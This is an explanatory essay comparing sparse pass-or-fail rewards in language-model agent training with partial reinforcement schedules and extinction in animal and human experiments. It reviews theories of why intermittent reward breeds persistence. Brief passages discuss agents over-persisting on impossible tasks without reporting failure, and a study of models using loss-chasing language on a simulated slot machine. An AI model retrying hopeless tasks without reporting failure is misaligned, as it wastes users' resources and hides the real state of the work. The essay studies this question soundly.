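# Sparse pass-or-fail rewards in AI agent training, read as partial reinforcement schedules

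## Intermittent reward in the laboratory and pass-or-fail reward in agent training

Partial reinforcement means rewarding only some instances of a response. Psychologists have studied it for decades, mostly in rats and pigeons. One of their best-known findings is that after rewards stop, animals that were rewarded only occasionally often keep responding longer than animals that were rewarded every time. Since about 2024, AI developers have trained language models by a procedure that looks roughly similar. The model works through a task, and an automatic check passes or fails the result, with most results failing on long tasks. The resemblance suggests that such models might also persist at tasks that cannot succeed, but whether that follows depends on the details of both procedures.

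### Schedules and extinction

In the standard experiment, a hungry rat presses a lever and a dispenser drops a food pellet. Under continuous reinforcement every press brings a pellet, and under partial reinforcement only some presses do. A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines which ones. Ratio schedules are based on the number of presses. On a fixed ratio of ten, every tenth press brings a pellet. On a variable ratio of ten, the required number of presses changes from pellet to pellet (three, then 17, then ten) but averages ten. Interval schedules are based on time, and the first press after a certain time has passed brings a pellet. The classification goes back to Charles Ferster and B. F. Skinner's *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957). *Modeling VI and VDRL feedback functions* (2021) notes that a computer can now draw the requirements at random, whereas experimenters once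 had to decide how many values to put on a list. In the simplest random version, each press has the same fixed chance of bringing a pellet.

Then the experimenter turns off the dispenser. Extinction means both this phase, in which a formerly rewarded response no longer earns reward, and the decline in responding that follows. Skinner recorded his first extinction curve by accident, when the dispenser jammed while he was out of the room and the rat kept pressing. A missing pellet is nonreward, the absence of a reward that could have come. Nonreward differs from a punishment such as an electric shock, which adds something unpleasant.

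The partial reinforcement extinction effect is the finding that extinction is slower after partial than after continuous reinforcement. This is surprising because a rat that has received more pellets would be expected to have learned the response better and to keep it longer. Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell (2024), in *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, note that the effect has been a problem for many theories that tie the likelihood of a response to the strength of what the animal has learned. Anselme and Güntürkün (2026) list it among the "paradoxes" of extinction and offer an ecological explanation, in which an animal that keeps trying after a loss is still there when food returns. Cazares, in *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory*, reports no such effect for learned fear in one strain of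 mice.

### One step of agent training

Here, an AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a search engine or a command line. In *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, a survey of the field, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) contrast agent training with the older kind, in which the model gives one reply to one prompt. An agent acts many times, and each result changes what it sees next. In the survey's general scheme, the agent receives a reward for completing the task, possibly smaller rewards for progress along the way, and otherwise 0.

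In a typical software task, the prompt contains a bug report and the model has to fix the bug. The model writes a command to search the code, reads the results, edits a file, runs some tests, reads an error message and edits again, until it declares the work finished. A separate program then checks and scores the result. The whole run, from prompt to score, is called an episode. Lambert's textbook on training language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a small example in which the model must write a function for Fibonacci numbers. Three tests compare the function's output with known values, and the reward is 1 if all three pass and 0 if any fails. Some developers instead give partial credit for the share of tests passed. A score from an automatic check like this is called a verifiable reward.

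A single score is hard to interpret, since a pass on an easy task means less than a pass on a hard one. The training program therefore samples several episodes, called rollouts, of the same task from the same model. These form a group, and they differ because the model picks its words partly at random. In a common method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the group's average score serves as the baseline, the reward to be expected on that task. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the baseline. If one of eight rollouts passes, the baseline is 0.125, so the pass has an advantage of 0.875 and each failure has an advantage of −0.125. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the learned parameters that determine its behaviour, to make the actions in the passing rollout more likely and those in the failures somewhat less likely.

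If all eight rollouts fail, each one's reward equals the group average, so every advantage is zero. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) write in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* that in this case "the group teaches nothing". The program moves on to other tasks and returns to this one later. Lambert writes that training can go through the same small set of problems hundreds or thousands of times.

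Agent training has no equivalent of the animal eating the pellet, because the score goes to the program that updates the weights and the model does not normally read it. During an episode, the model reads the output of its tools, including error messages.

### Why long tasks rarely pay

An agent has many chances to go wrong in a long task. If each step had a 95 per cent chance of being right and no mistake could be repaired, an agent would complete a ten-step task about 60 per cent of the time and a fifty-step task about 8 per cent. Real agents notice and repair some of their mistakes, so their success need not fall that steeply. But a pass-or-fail check gives no reward for work that is nearly right.

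In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) train agents to plan trips with six search tools. Under their strictest reward design, a plan scores 1 only if it satisfies every common-sense rule and every hard constraint, such as the budget. Before reinforcement learning, their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, satisfied 77.1 per cent of the individual common-sense checks, but only 33.1 per cent of its plans satisfied all of them, and only 19.7 per cent met the hard constraints as well. The two smaller models started at 12.2 and 6.9 per cent. Kimi-K2.5, a far larger model that Wu and colleagues count among the top tier, stayed below 15 per cent.

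Wu and colleagues got the three models to these starting points by first having them imitate successful runs by a stronger model. Before that, the models succeeded between 0 and 0.1 per cent of the time, which would have left reinforcement learning with almost nothing to reinforce. Reward in agent training therefore cannot be too rare, because training does not get started if no attempt ever passes. Reward becomes more common as the model improves. After training on the strict pass-or-fail reward, the three models reached 33.8, 46.6 and 60.9 per cent on the test set. Failure can still be the usual outcome after training. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), software engineering agents trained only on the pass-or-fail check averaged 31.0 per cent accuracy, or 45.0 per cent if one success in three tries was enough.

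Delay adds to the difficulty because the outcome reward usually arrives only after the episode ends, and a 0 at the end of a long episode does not show which action caused the failure. According to *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model must work out implicitly how an observed failure should change its behaviour.

### The comparison and its chief rival

The two procedures seem to match. At a success rate of 6.9 per cent, about one rollout in 14 or 15 is rewarded. If the whole rollout counts as the response, this is a random-ratio schedule. The success rate differs from task to task, so *F-GRPO* (2026), which analyses this type of training, defines a separate probability of success for each prompt. It also notes that some developers score a failure as −1 instead of 0, a penalty with no equivalent when a lever press simply produces no food. A rat trained on such a schedule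 keeps pressing the lever after the food dispenser is turned off. Would an agent trained this way keep editing and rerunning its tests when the task cannot succeed?

An impossible task here is one that the agent cannot complete by the intended means. The designer may have made it impossible on purpose, or a faulty test may reject every correct answer. Persistence is how long the agent continues after it starts failing. Developers often want persistence because agents can solve many hard problems after several failed attempts. Over-persistence is continuing when it would be better to stop or report failure.

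An agent's failure to stop can have a simpler explanation than the partial reinforcement effect. Under a pass-or-fail reward, an agent that gives up after twenty steps and correctly reports a broken test scores 0. An agent that continues for two hundred steps and fails also scores 0, but the same persistence sometimes earns a 1 on other tasks. If extra steps carry no penalty, the reward favours continuing, whether passes are rare or common. To demonstrate a partial reinforcement effect, two agents with equal skill and equal incentives to continue would have to differ in persistence because one had succeeded less often in training. Forty retries of a hopeless task are not by themselves evidence of this effect.

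### Three time scales of repeated failure

Repeated failure for the rat is a run of unrewarded presses, and the rat learns from them during the run. When the term is applied to a language-model agent, it can refer to events on three time scales, which differ in what the agent can see and whether anything in it changes.

Within an episode, an agent may enter a retry loop, in which it tries something, sees it fail and tries again. The model's weights stay fixed throughout, but the earlier failures remain in the text it reads, so it can use them as evidence. That evidence is often ambiguous. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues point out that a call to a software library may fail because of a typing error, an unreliable test or a new version of the library that works differently. The first two may justify another try, while the last calls for a change of method. None of these failures is equivalent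 to a reward withheld from the rat, since in a pass-or-fail setup no reward is due before the end of the episode.

Across training, the failures are whole rollouts that score 0, and these do change the weights, at least when another rollout in the group passed. But each rollout starts from the prompt alone, so a model attempting a task for the fortieth time gets the same text as it did the first time. Earlier attempts affect it only through the weights. A rat, by contrast, can remember yesterday's unrewarded presses in today's session, and some explanations of the partial reinforcement effect rely on such memories.

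After training, developers release the model and people use it with fixed weights. Its attempts are no longer scored, so this period resembles the extinction phase, but without the learning that makes responding decline in animals. An agent that wasted an hour on an impossible task on Monday will approach the same task on Tuesday with the same inclinations. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), an experiment on how models react when a supposedly perfect tool breaks, notes that if a model has no memory across sessions, earlier failures do not weaken its expectations when it meets a new one. Some agents keep notes between sessions, which can change what the model reads but not its weights, so any decline in retrying during use has to come from the text the model is given.

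A developer could come closer to reproducing the rat's extinction by continuing to train the model on tasks that no longer give a reward. With the plain group comparison, though, a batch made up entirely of failures would yield no advantages, so the model would learn nothing from it. Its tendency to persist would stay unchanged, whereas a partially rewarded rat's persistence slowly declines.

In the laboratory, an animal presses a lever both during the reward phase and during the test of persistence, and it learns throughout. The worry about agents is that the rate of reward during training affects persistence within a single episode, perhaps months later and with the weights fixed. This difference complicates the comparison a good deal, and anyone applying the animal result to agents has to explain how reward in training could affect later persistence.

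### Earlier comparisons

The link between animal conditioning and reinforcement learning is familiar. Harvard's *Pivotal role of reinforcement learning in modern large language models*, an introduction for general readers, presents Skinner's work as a precursor to reinforcement learning. A narrower proposal is that rare reward in training makes language-model agents persist, as partial reinforcement does with rats. A short search of preprints and the wider web in 2026 found no work that makes this argument in full or tests it. This is only weak evidence that the idea is new, and an earlier version may well exist in a blog post or under other terms.

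*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* comes closest to the vocabulary of reinforcement schedules. The study had three small open models use a tool that failed at rates between one in five and one in 10,000, and tracked the confidence they stated. In five of the seven usable runs of one model, confidence returned to near its earlier level within six trials, and in the other two it never did. The paper likens this recovery to behaviour under variable-ratio schedules, but calls the parallel "structural, not motivational" because the models received no reward and had nothing to gain by continuing. Another difference is that the rare event in the study was a failure, whereas on a lean ratio schedule it is a success.

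*Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025) tested six models on a simulated slot machine and measured, among other things, how often they used language about chasing losses. Five of the six used it more often when they could vary their bets, and all six did when the prompt gave them a goal. The study changed the situation facing models that were already trained, so it leaves open whether a model's reward history matters.

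Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues study training and ask almost the same question, though they cite no work on animal learning. They reason that reinforcement learning on outcomes might make an agent more stubborn, because the familiar action usually earns the reward, or more responsive, because switching at the right moment also earns it. In their experiments with small models in an artificial puzzle world, it could do either, depending on how often the right action succeeded during training.

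## What the animal experiments found and where the effect fails

One of the earliest demonstrations of the partial reinforcement extinction effect used people. In 1939 Lloyd Humphreys trained volunteers to blink at a signal that came just before a puff of air to the eye. For one group the puff followed every signal, and for another it followed a random half of them. Both groups learned to blink. When the puffs stopped, the group that had received them half the time kept blinking longer. This was classical conditioning, in which the puff arrives whatever the person does. Hilton (1967) says Humphreys's work was an important stimulus for later research, but notes that most of the animal evidence comes from instrumental tasks, in which the animal must act to get the reward.

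Rat researchers often use a runway, a straight alley with a start box at one end and a goal box at the other. In *Individual differences in proactive interference in rats (Rattus Norvegicus)*, the experimenters put a rat in the start box, opened the doors after ten seconds and let it run to the goal box, where it found food on about half of its runs, in irregular order. Each rat made two runs a day, five to six minutes apart, for ten days. During extinction, the goal box is always empty, and researchers measure how long the rat keeps running. Every rat in this study received partial reward, because the researchers regarded the effect as well documented and wanted to compare individuals. Testing the effect itself requires another group that finds food on every run.

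Choosing that comparison group is difficult because the two groups can't be matched on both runs and food. If both make the same number of runs, the continuously rewarded rats get twice as much food. If both get the same amount of food, the partially rewarded rats make twice as many runs and have more practice. Papini, Penagos-Corzo and Pérez-Acosta (2019), in *Avian Emotions*, describe a runway experiment with pigeons that included two continuous groups, one matched to the partial group in runs and the other in rewards. The partial group persisted longer than either, so neither practice nor the amount of food can explain the difference.

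In experiments from 1962, Herbert Jenkins, working with pigeons, and John Theios, working with rats in a runway, inserted a period of continuous reward between partial reward and extinction. If persistence depended only on the most recent conditions, the continuous reward should have removed it. Animals with a history of partial reward still kept responding longer in extinction than animals that had only ever had continuous reward. Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025), in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, cite a 1971 study by Wong, Lee and Novier that reported the same kind of lasting effect in two inbred strains of mice. Passes also become more common over time in agent training, so if the effect occurs in these models at all, a later stretch of frequent success would not necessarily cancel it.

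Persistence can also spread from one task to another. *Working Memory and Reinforcement Schedule Jointly Determine Reinforcement Learning in Children* (Segers, Beckers and colleagues, 2018) cites a 1976 experiment by McCuller, Wong and Amsel in which persistence acquired by pressing a bar on a fixed ratio carried over to extinction in a runway. It also cites work with human adults that suggests persistence increases generally after repeated partial reward.

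### Children who stop earning coins

Segers and colleagues ran their own experiment with 87 children aged six to ten. On each trial, two pictures flashed on a screen one after the other, each showing either a moon or a sun, and the child had to press the matching buttons in reverse order. The children had to work out this rule from the coins that appeared after correct answers. For 39 children every correct answer earned a coin, and for the other 48 only six in ten did. After 120 trials the coins stopped, and the children continued for another 80 trials.

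During training, the continuously rewarded children answered 74.85 per cent of trials correctly and the partially rewarded children 65.69 per cent. After the coins stopped, the continuously rewarded children fell to 51.31 per cent and the partially rewarded children to 58.65 per cent, so the group that had learned the rule better abandoned it more. The difference remained when Segers and colleagues adjusted for each child's accuracy at the end of training, although the schedule then explained only about 8 per cent of the remaining variation. The children's working memory, tested separately, was related to how well they learned but not to how long they persisted.

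The experiment measured whether a child kept using the old rule, not when the child would give up, since the number of trials was fixed. A child who has received a coin for every correct answer has good reason to take a missing coin as a sign that the answer was wrong and to try another order of buttons, while a child whose correct answers often earned nothing has less reason to change. Some of the behavior counted as extinction may therefore be a sensible search for a new rule.

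### Adults with somewhere else to go

In most conditioning experiments the animal has one way to earn food, but people usually have alternatives. *The partial-reinforcement extinction effect and the contingent-sampling hypothesis* (Hochman and Erev, 2013) examined what difference alternatives make. Its starting point was a conflict between laboratory and field research. Laboratory studies supported the idea that partial reward makes learning more robust, so programmes that try to encourage a behaviour should do better by rewarding it only sometimes, but field research did not.

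In Hochman and Erev's first experiment, adults chose repeatedly between options, one of which the experimenters promoted with rewards. Partial reward made people more likely to keep choosing the promoted option after the rewards ended. But it also made them less likely to choose it during training, and this loss was much larger than the later gain. In the second experiment, which varied how attractive the alternative was, partial reward reduced choices of the promoted option overall when the alternative was relatively attractive and increased them when it was relatively unattractive.

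The children's results show a small version of the same trade-off. The partially rewarded children did better after the coins stopped but gave slightly fewer correct answers over the whole session, about 126 out of 200 compared with about 131 for the continuously rewarded children. These totals are the averages multiplied by the number of trials.

Hochman and Erev reproduced their results with a model in which a person recalls similar past situations and picks the option that brought the most reward in them. The model fit best when it treated situations as similar if their last four outcomes matched. If rewards come at random half the time, about one in 16 sequences of four outcomes is all misses, and the next choice is still rewarded half the time. A person with this history who gets four misses at the start of extinction can therefore remember times when it was worth continuing, whereas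 a person who was always rewarded has no such memories. This model is one of several explanations of the effect, and they make different predictions for other learners.

Animals also use an alternative if they have one. Papini and colleagues describe pigeons that could peck a second key to turn off all the lights in the box. The birds used this key more when food had stopped or came less often, even though pecking it did not bring the next meal any sooner. A bird with only one key lacks this option, so its continued pecking is weak evidence of what it would do if it could leave.

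### What counts as persistence

The effect can shrink or even reverse depending on how an experimenter measures it. In *Resistance to extinction and rate of lever-pulling in human subjects*, Van Fleet (1963) cites a generalisation that William Jenkins and Julian Stanley drew from the literature in 1950. They held that, other things being equal, partial reward produces more resistance to extinction than continuous reward when the measure is single responses. That condition matters because, once the pellets stop, a rat trained on a fixed ratio of ten has to press ten times before it misses an expected pellet, while a rat trained on continuous reward misses one with every press.

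Some researchers therefore count missed rewards instead of responses. *Affective–associative two-process theory*, a computational account of the effect, attributes this approach to Gallistel and Gibbon and to Nevin. In their view, an animal used to infrequent reward needs more unrewarded responses to detect that conditions have changed, so it may respond more only because the evidence arrives more slowly.

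The averages from Segers and colleagues are enough to work out three different measures for the same children:

| Measure during extinction | Continuous reward | Partial reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in 80 trials | 41 | 47 |
| Share of the training level that remained | 69% | 89% |
| Coins missed, at the old rate of pay | 41 | 28 |

The partially rewarded children look somewhat more persistent by the raw count of correct answers and much more persistent relative to where they started. But at the old rate of six coins for every ten correct answers, their 47 answers would have earned only 28 coins. The continuously rewarded children kept giving correct answers through 41 missed coins, so they persisted more by this measure. The choice of measure can therefore change which group appears more persistent. Because every child had to complete all 80 trials, these figures do not show how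 many missed coins it takes to make a child stop.

Different starting rates also make results hard to interpret. Sanderson and colleagues discuss a 2024 experiment by Mallea and colleagues in which mice responded more to a signal always followed by food than to a shorter signal followed by food half the time. In extinction, responding to the first signal fell from its higher level but never dropped below responding to the second. Mallea and colleagues concluded that partial reward had slowed extinction. Sanderson and colleagues doubt that the speeds of two declines can be compared when they start at different levels. Anselme and Güntürkün note that the effect also occurs when response rates are equal before extinction begins, so the objection does not apply to the whole literature.

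### Equal reward rates and the missing effect in mice

Under partial reward, a smaller proportion of attempts succeed than under continuous reward, and the animal usually also gets less food for the time it spends. Experimenters can separate these two differences by changing how long each attempt lasts. For example, a ten-second signal that leads to food half the time and a twenty-second signal that always leads to food both provide, on average, one pellet for every twenty seconds of signal.

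Sanderson and colleagues used this method with mice. A sound played for a variable time, and when it ended a sugar pellet might drop into a food tray. The researchers measured how often each mouse put its head into the tray during the sound. In one experiment, 16 mice heard sounds averaging ten seconds, with a pellet on half the trials, and 15 mice heard sounds averaging twenty seconds, with a pellet on every trial. Once the pellets stopped, the two groups reduced their visits at similar rates. The statistical evidence favored no difference over some difference by only about two to one, so this experiment alone could have missed a modest effect.

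Another experiment compared the schedules within each of 16 mice, using sounds for one schedule and lights for the other. Again the mice stopped responding to both at about the same pace, and the evidence against a different rate of decline was much stronger, at roughly a hundred to one. Comparing schedules within one animal can blur a difference between them, because what the animal learns about one signal can spread to another. Sanderson and colleagues therefore kept one signal of each type paired with food throughout extinction, so that the mice had to tell the signals apart. This kind of comparison does not always remove the effect, since studies of pigeons have found it within individual birds.

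The mice had learned how often food followed each signal. On trials without food, just after the signal ended and the expected pellet failed to arrive, they visited the tray more if food had always followed that signal than if it had followed half the time. However, this knowledge did not affect how quickly they stopped responding during the signal.

Sanderson and colleagues cite a series of experiments by Harris and his co-workers in which partial reward did slow extinction in rats, even with reward rates held equal. Mice have also shown the effect in runways and in learned fear of a shock, but those studies did not equalise reward rates, and an experiment mentioned earlier found no effect on fear in one strain. Sanderson and colleagues do not know why their own mice failed to show it.

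All of these signal-and-food experiments use classical conditioning, since the pellet arrives whether or not the mouse visits the tray. This procedure has long produced the effect less reliably. Hilton wrote in 1967 that the effect was easy to replicate in instrumental tasks, but that the few attempts with classically conditioned animals had met with extreme difficulty. The later work with rats shows that the effect can appear under classical conditioning. An agent's reward depends on what it does, so the instrumental experiments are the closer comparison.

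### Time, species and effort

The time between attempts matters for some animals. Papini and colleagues report that toads running down an alley for water persisted longer after partial reward when runs were 15 seconds apart, but not when they were 300 seconds apart. With short gaps, an animal may still carry some trace of the previous outcome when it starts the next run and learn to respond in its presence, which requires no lasting memory of failure. But pigeons and quail show the effect with only one trial a day, so a short-lived trace cannot fully explain it in those species.

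Delay after training can also matter. In a 2022 rat experiment by Norton and Harris, cited by Sanderson and colleagues, the effect was weaker when extinction did not begin promptly. An agent's fixed weights do not decay between training and use the way an animal's memory might.

Papini and colleagues compared how three drugs act on pigeons and rats, and concluded that the two species probably reach similar behaviour by different mechanisms. A sedative that eliminates the effect in rats only delayed it in pigeons. Haloperidol, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor, makes no significant difference to the effect in rats but eliminated it in pigeons. Nicotine strengthens the effect in rats but eliminated it in pigeons.

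Reward size also affects species differently. According to *Resistance to Extinction*, a textbook chapter, larger rewards lead to faster extinction when every response is rewarded, and a longer period of continuous reward can also speed extinction. But the pigeons in the runway experiment with two comparison groups stopped sooner after small rewards than after large ones. They still showed the usual effect of partial reward, so a species can resemble rats in one respect and differ in another.

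Effort is a more recent addition to the list. *Working Hard for Nothing* (Pinkston, 2026), a poster presented at a psychology conference in May 2026, reported on eight rats that had learned to obtain food in a high-effort task and a low-effort task. After four days without food, effort had significantly reduced persistence. This is preliminary evidence from few animals, and the abstract does not give the size of the difference, but it counts against a simple view that working hard for a reward makes an animal slower to give up.

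### Bursts and new behaviour

When reward stops, animals sometimes respond faster, harder or for longer before their responding declines, which psychologists call an extinction burst. Anselme and Güntürkün report that bursts are most common after continuous reward and after generous reward, such as six pellets a trial instead of one. They also report that animals with a history of partial reward do not show bursts. They compare the burst to European badgers switching from digging with one foreleg to digging with both when they don't find food quickly. Giving an animal another source of reward eliminates the burst and makes the animal stop the old response sooner.

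An extinction burst is easy to confuse with the partial reinforcement effect, but the two tend to come from different reward histories. When reward stops, a continuously rewarded animal may respond rapidly for a short time and then quit, while a partially rewarded one continues at its usual pace for much longer. Counting only the first few responses could make the continuously rewarded animal look more persistent.

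Animals also try other responses. A pigeon may start pecking a key that has never been rewarded, or return to one that stopped being rewarded earlier. Psychologists call this return to an earlier response resurgence. In a typical experiment, an animal learns one response, then learns another after the first is no longer rewarded. When the rewards for the second response also stop, the animal goes back to the first. Anselme and Güntürkün point out that most laboratory equipment allows very few responses, so experiments rarely capture this variety. In the wild, honey badgers that find nothing in one place quickly switch to other prey and maintain their food intake.

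The partial reinforcement effect concerns the particular response that used to earn the reward, so it is important to specify what an animal or agent is persisting at. An animal that leaves an empty patch to search elsewhere has given up on the patch but is still looking for food. Likewise, an agent that abandons one method and tries five others is still working on the task, but trying different methods is not the kind of persistence the effect describes.

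### What a new kind of learner might inherit

Researchers have found the effect in animals as different as rats, quail and toads, and in children, so it is reasonable to look for it in a new learner whose reward depends on what it does. But Sanderson and colleagues did not find it in mice under careful conditions, so we can't assume that an untested learner will show it. The size of the effect is even less certain because it depends so much on how it is measured.

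Any comparison of agents would also need a definition of "less often rewarded". Suppose one agent takes 1,000 actions per task and passes every task, while another takes 500 actions per task and passes half of them. Both average one pass per 1,000 actions, but only the second ever fails. The rat experiments suggest that this difference could affect persistence, while the mouse experiments suggest it might not.

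The alternative to continuing also matters. Under a pass-or-fail reward, an agent earns nothing by stopping early, so its situation resembles the condition in which Hochman and Erev found that partial reward increased the promoted behaviour overall. But the lack of reward for stopping could also explain the agent's persistence by itself.

At least one artificial learner shows the effect. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* describes a simulation by Redish and colleagues in which a reinforcement learning program used the time since its last reward to judge whether it was still in the same situation. After partial reward, the program treated a long gap as normal and took longer to stop responding. Unlike this program, a language-model agent normally cannot keep track of its own rewards.

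## Rival explanations of why intermittent reward produces persistence

Explanations of the partial reinforcement extinction effect differ over what an animal learns from a missed reward. It may learn how often food comes, that disappointment often precedes food, or a tendency not to press. These explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when an experimenter changes the order of the rewards, their rate or the animal's ability to remember them.

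### Noticing that the food has stopped

One of the oldest explanations, associated with work by Mowrer and Jones in the 1940s, is that partially rewarded animals take longer to notice extinction. For a rat that has received a pellet for every press, the first unrewarded press is new, whereas a rat that usually gets a pellet for one press in four has already been through many runs of unrewarded presses, so the start of extinction looks like ordinary training.

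If each press has a one-in-four chance of bringing a pellet, the chance of n misses in a row is 0.75 to the power n. Ten straight misses still have a chance of almost 6 per cent, so a rat on this schedule could reasonably wait longer before concluding that anything has changed. By the same reasoning, a rat on continuous reward should stop after one or two misses. Animals actually continue much longer, so they are probably not doing this calculation.

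In Gallistel and Gibbon's account, as *Affective–associative two-process theory* describes it, how long an animal keeps responding without reward depends on how many expected rewards have failed to arrive. Suppose it stops after missing k expected rewards, and each trial was previously rewarded with probability p. After N unrewarded trials it has missed N × p expected rewards, so it stops when N = k/p. If k is 10, an animal that always received food stops after 10 trials and one that received food a quarter of the time stops after 40, when each has missed 10 expected rewards.

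Gallistel and Gibbon also treat time as more basic than trials, and there is good evidence that animals track rewards over time. Sanderson and colleagues cite experiments in which rats learned about as fast from a ten-second signal followed by food a third of the time as from a thirty-second signal always followed by food. Both arrangements give one pellet per thirty seconds of signal. The equal-rate extinction experiments with mice described earlier also fit this view, but Harris's with rats do not.

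The experiments by Jenkins and Theios are hard to explain if persistence depends only on how easily an animal notices that reward has stopped. Continuous reward just before extinction should have made the missing food obvious, yet the earlier unrewarded trials still had a lasting effect.

### Frustration as a signal to continue

*Frustrative nonreward* (Green, Leibenluft and colleagues, 2026), a review of a century of research on frustration, defines it as the negative emotion that follows when an expected reward is missing, reduced, delayed or out of reach. An animal that expects no reward is therefore not frustrated when none comes. In 1928 an experimenter in Edward Tolman's laboratory led monkeys to expect a banana, then gave them lettuce. Monkeys normally accept lettuce, but these rejected it, and some became aggressive towards the experimenter.

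Abram Amsel explained persistence through frustration. A rat in a runway first finds food often enough to expect it, so an empty goal box frustrates it. After several empty runs, it starts to anticipate frustration as soon as it enters the runway, while still expecting food. *How to Improve Behavioral Parent and Teacher Training for Children with ADHD* describes the result as a conflict between approaching and avoiding, which a learner must learn to tolerate in order to persist. If the rat runs anyway and finds food, it is rewarded while anticipating frustration. After enough of these runs, the anticipation itself prompts the rat to run.

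During extinction, both groups of rats become frustrated on every run. The partially rewarded rats have learned to run while frustrated, but the continuously rewarded rats have not, so frustration drives them away from the goal. Persistence therefore depends on how often reward has followed anticipated frustration, and the percentage of rewarded runs matters only because it affects how often that happens.

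Green and colleagues compare this process to an experiment in which Ivan Pavlov repeatedly gave dogs food after an electric shock to the leg. The dogs eventually salivated at the shock instead of pulling the leg away. Psychologists call this counterconditioning, and in Amsel's theory food changes an animal's response to frustration in the same way. Without counterconditioning, frustration should make an animal leave, and Green and colleagues suggest that frustration evolved partly to break an animal's attachment to places that no longer provide food. Amsel also predicted that children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder would not persist after intermittent reward because they do not develop this tolerance for frustration.

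Some of the evidence that nonreward energises behaviour comes from experiments with two runways placed end to end. Rats run faster in the second runway after finding the first goal box empty than after finding food in it. But this could also be because eating slows them down. A version of the experiment in a conditioning box suggests that both explanations are partly right. When the gap between the two parts of a trial was lengthened from two seconds to as much as twenty, the difference disappeared, because animals responded more slowly after a missed reward and faster after food than they had with the shorter gap.

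Drug and brain damage studies provide more direct evidence about persistence. According to Green and colleagues, both the anti-anxiety drug chlordiazepoxide and damage to the hippocampus eliminated the partial reinforcement extinction effect in runways. This is consistent with an older proposal by Gray, described in *Neuropsychological Theory as a Basis for Clinical Translation of Animal Models*, that anti-anxiety drugs work largely through the hippocampus and a connected region called the septum. Rats also normally drink much less sugar water after experimenters weaken it, but earlier partial reward reduces this reaction. Giving chlordiazepoxide before the unrewarded sessions removed this protection. Amsel's theory predicts this result if the drug stops rats from feeling frustrated and so from learning to cope with frustration.

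However, these results do not show that emotion is crucial. Green and colleagues also report that chlordiazepoxide given after a session interferes with the rat's memory of a reduced reward, so the drug could weaken persistence by impairing memory. The hippocampus is also important for memory. In another task, rats with a disrupted hippocampus kept choosing a lever whose reward had fallen from 12 pellets to two, while normal rats switched to the alternative. The hippocampus can therefore support either persistence or flexibility, depending on the task.

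Persistence also transfers between tasks, as in the lever-and-runway experiment described earlier. Green and colleagues cite a study in which persistence carried over to a new apparatus, a new response and a different motivational state. The two situations share little except the experience of missing a reward, so this is some of the best evidence for Amsel's explanation. In a related experiment, rats that had time to recover fully from a weakened sugar solution later showed no special reaction to a reduced reward in a runway, compared with rats that had experienced the weakened solution only once.

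Recent work has looked for the process in individual brain cells. Many dopamine neurons become less active when an expected reward does not arrive, but researchers found some that became more active in rats working for uncertain rewards. Stimulating the connections from dopamine neurons to the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, during missed rewards made rats keep trying even after complete extinction. Green and colleagues consider these neurons a possible basis for counterconditioning. The findings cannot establish that the rats feel frustrated.

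### Remembering the last failure

E. J. Capaldi's sequential theory also holds that failure becomes a cue for running, but the cue is a memory instead of an emotion. A rat that finds the goal box empty remembers the failure when it starts the next run. If that run ends in food, the memory becomes a signal to run. During extinction, when food is no longer given, each failure leaves the rat with the same memory, so it keeps running. A rat that was rewarded on every training run never received food while remembering a failure, so its memories of failure during extinction do not encourage it to run.

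Seitz and colleagues call the two theories quite similar, but Capaldi's requires less of a learner, which would need only to remember recent outcomes and act on that memory.

In this theory, the order of rewards also matters. If a rat fails three times in a row and the next run is rewarded, its memory of three failures becomes a signal to continue. Two schedules with the same percentage of rewarded runs can therefore train the rat very differently. In the sequences below, N is a run without reward and R is a rewarded run.

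| Order of 12 runs | Share rewarded | Failure runs that end in reward | Length of those runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| N R N R N R N R N R N R | 50% | 6 | 1 |
| N N N R R R N N N R R R | 50% | 2 | 3 |
| R R R R R R N N N N N N | 50% | 0 | none |
| N N N R R R R R R R R R | 75% | 1 | 3 |

The rat with alternating outcomes learns six times that food follows a single failure. The rat with failures in threes learns only twice that food follows a run of three, but this should help more once extinction has lasted several trials. The rat with six rewards followed by six failures never gets food after a failure. Unless it remembers those failures in its next rewarded session, the theory gives no reason to expect it to persist, even though half its runs were rewarded. The rat rewarded 75 per cent of the time could persist longer than the one on the alternating schedule, because it has received food after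 three straight failures. Testing the theory therefore requires the full sequence of outcomes.

Bouton and his co-workers found evidence for a related idea, that animals learn which outcome tends to follow which. According to *The effect of gradual extinction training*, they gave animals occasional food during extinction, so rewarded trials were no longer reliably followed by more rewarded trials. When regular food returned, these animals resumed responding more slowly than animals that had gone through ordinary extinction. Hochman and Erev's model of human choice also relies on memory of which outcome tends to follow which.

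Experiments with different gaps between trials give mixed support to Capaldi's theory. The toads that needed short gaps between runs to become persistent may soon have forgotten the last failure. The pigeons and quail had one trial a day, so they would have to remember the failure overnight, which the theory allows.

### Both schedules in one animal

Amsel's and Capaldi's theories have the same problem when a single animal learns under both schedules. In 1999 Robert Rescorla mixed trials with a signal that always led to reward and trials with a signal that only sometimes did. Some trials with the reliable signal came just after a failure, so the animal received food while it was frustrated, on Amsel's theory, or while it remembered the failure, on Capaldi's. On either theory, it should have persisted equally with both signals during extinction, but its responding to the partially rewarded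 signal declined more slowly. Seitz and colleagues list three later studies that found the same pattern in rats.

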